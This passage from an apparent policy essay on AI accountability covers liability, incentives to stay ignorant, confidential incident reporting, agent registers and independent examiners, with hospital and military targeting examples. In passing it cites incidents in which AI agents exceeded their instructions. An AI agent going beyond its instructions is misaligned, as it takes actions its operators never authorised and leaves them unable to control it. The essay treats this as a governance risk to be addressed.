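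Allmendinger and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a warning from cybersecurity. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011 on disclosing cyber risks, companies disclosed them whether or not they were particularly exposed, so the disclosures became less useful for predicting breaches.

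Sharing a loss can also weaken each party's reason to prevent it. Suppose a test on the ward's notes costs €30,000 and would prevent an expected loss of €80,000. A hospital that bore the whole loss would pay for the test. If four parties each bore a quarter, the test would save each of them only €20,000, so none would pay for it alone, even though together they would gain €50,000. They could split the cost, but somebody would have to suggest the test and persuade the others it was necessary.

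A negligence rule can keep accountability from getting lost between provider and deployer if the party that skipped an obvious test has to bear the whole loss. But a court would have to determine whose job the test was, which is hard if nobody wrote that down.

Liability may also discourage a party from learning about faults, because a record of a fault can prove that the party knew about it. An integrator that never asks for logs saves money and has less evidence to disclose. Asking can also cause other problems for a company, as Anthropic found after it asked about a military operation.

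The law can reduce the benefit of ignorance by holding parties to what they ought to have known. Lawyers disagree about how far this works for AI. Reed and colleagues cite Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system reached its output. Blycha and colleagues answer that the legal test is whether a party could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. They argue that published incidents have put deployers on notice that AI agents may exceed their instructions. Their argument is stronger for common failures, such as an assistant misreading abbreviations, than for faults nobody has seen before.

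In a restricted environment, ignorance is the bigger danger because a party can stay uninformed by doing nothing. The contract could counter this by holding a party responsible for losses that agreed safety information would have prevented, if that party refused to send or receive it. It would need an exception for information that cannot legally be shared.

### Matching remedies to gaps

No single remedy covers all four gaps.

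| Remedy | Missing duty | Missing information | Missing power | Diluted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written responsibility table | Yes, if each task has one owner | No | Only if the owner also gets authority | Partly |
| Protected incident sharing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cleared independent examiner | Finds tasks that nobody owns | Yes, within the examiner's access | Only if the examiner can suspend use | Partly |
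| Public register of AI agents | Partly | No | Partly, by revoking permission | Yes, by naming someone responsible |
| Full liability of each manufacturer to the injured person | No | Partly, through court orders | No | Yes, for compensation |

A written responsibility table takes the least effort and should come first. Like the hospital's verification record for staging, it needs one named owner for each task. The parties should also ask each owner what information and authority the task requires. If a nurse has to report missed cases but nobody has to respond to them, the table has created a crumple zone, in which the nurse can be blamed for failures they have no power to fix.

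Protected incident sharing lets people report faults without automatically exposing themselves to punishment or publicity. In US aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. For AI, the non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially report malicious acts such as model tampering, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. A hospital could use a similar site for ordinary failures to warn other hospitals that a new model ignores certain abbreviations.

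Confidentiality may prevent injured people from using a protected report in court. A sensible compromise is to protect the report but not the underlying facts, so that a patient can still obtain the original logs. Sharing a warning also doesn't help if nobody who receives it can change the system.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that US companies report significant AI incidents to investors through the SEC. This could miss many incidents, because about three-quarters of those collected by Allmendinger and colleagues (6,771 of 9,001) involved no provider or deployer that files with the SEC, and most prison hospitals don't file either.

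Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI agent to at least one legally responsible person or organisation. Software would check the agent's permissions as it acts and could revoke them. This would help when agents from several companies work together, because current technical standards can identify an agent but don't establish who is legally responsible for it. The register wouldn't show that an agent was working from old data, though, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing among the open questions.

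An examiner with security clearance could review a secret targeting system by comparing a sample of its target entries with recent satellite images and checking whether analysts' notes reach the people who approve strikes. This might find an old entry for a building that is now a school, whether the error came from a person, a database or an AI model. The examiner would also need the power to suspend a target until someone corrects the entry, because otherwise the finding could go unread.
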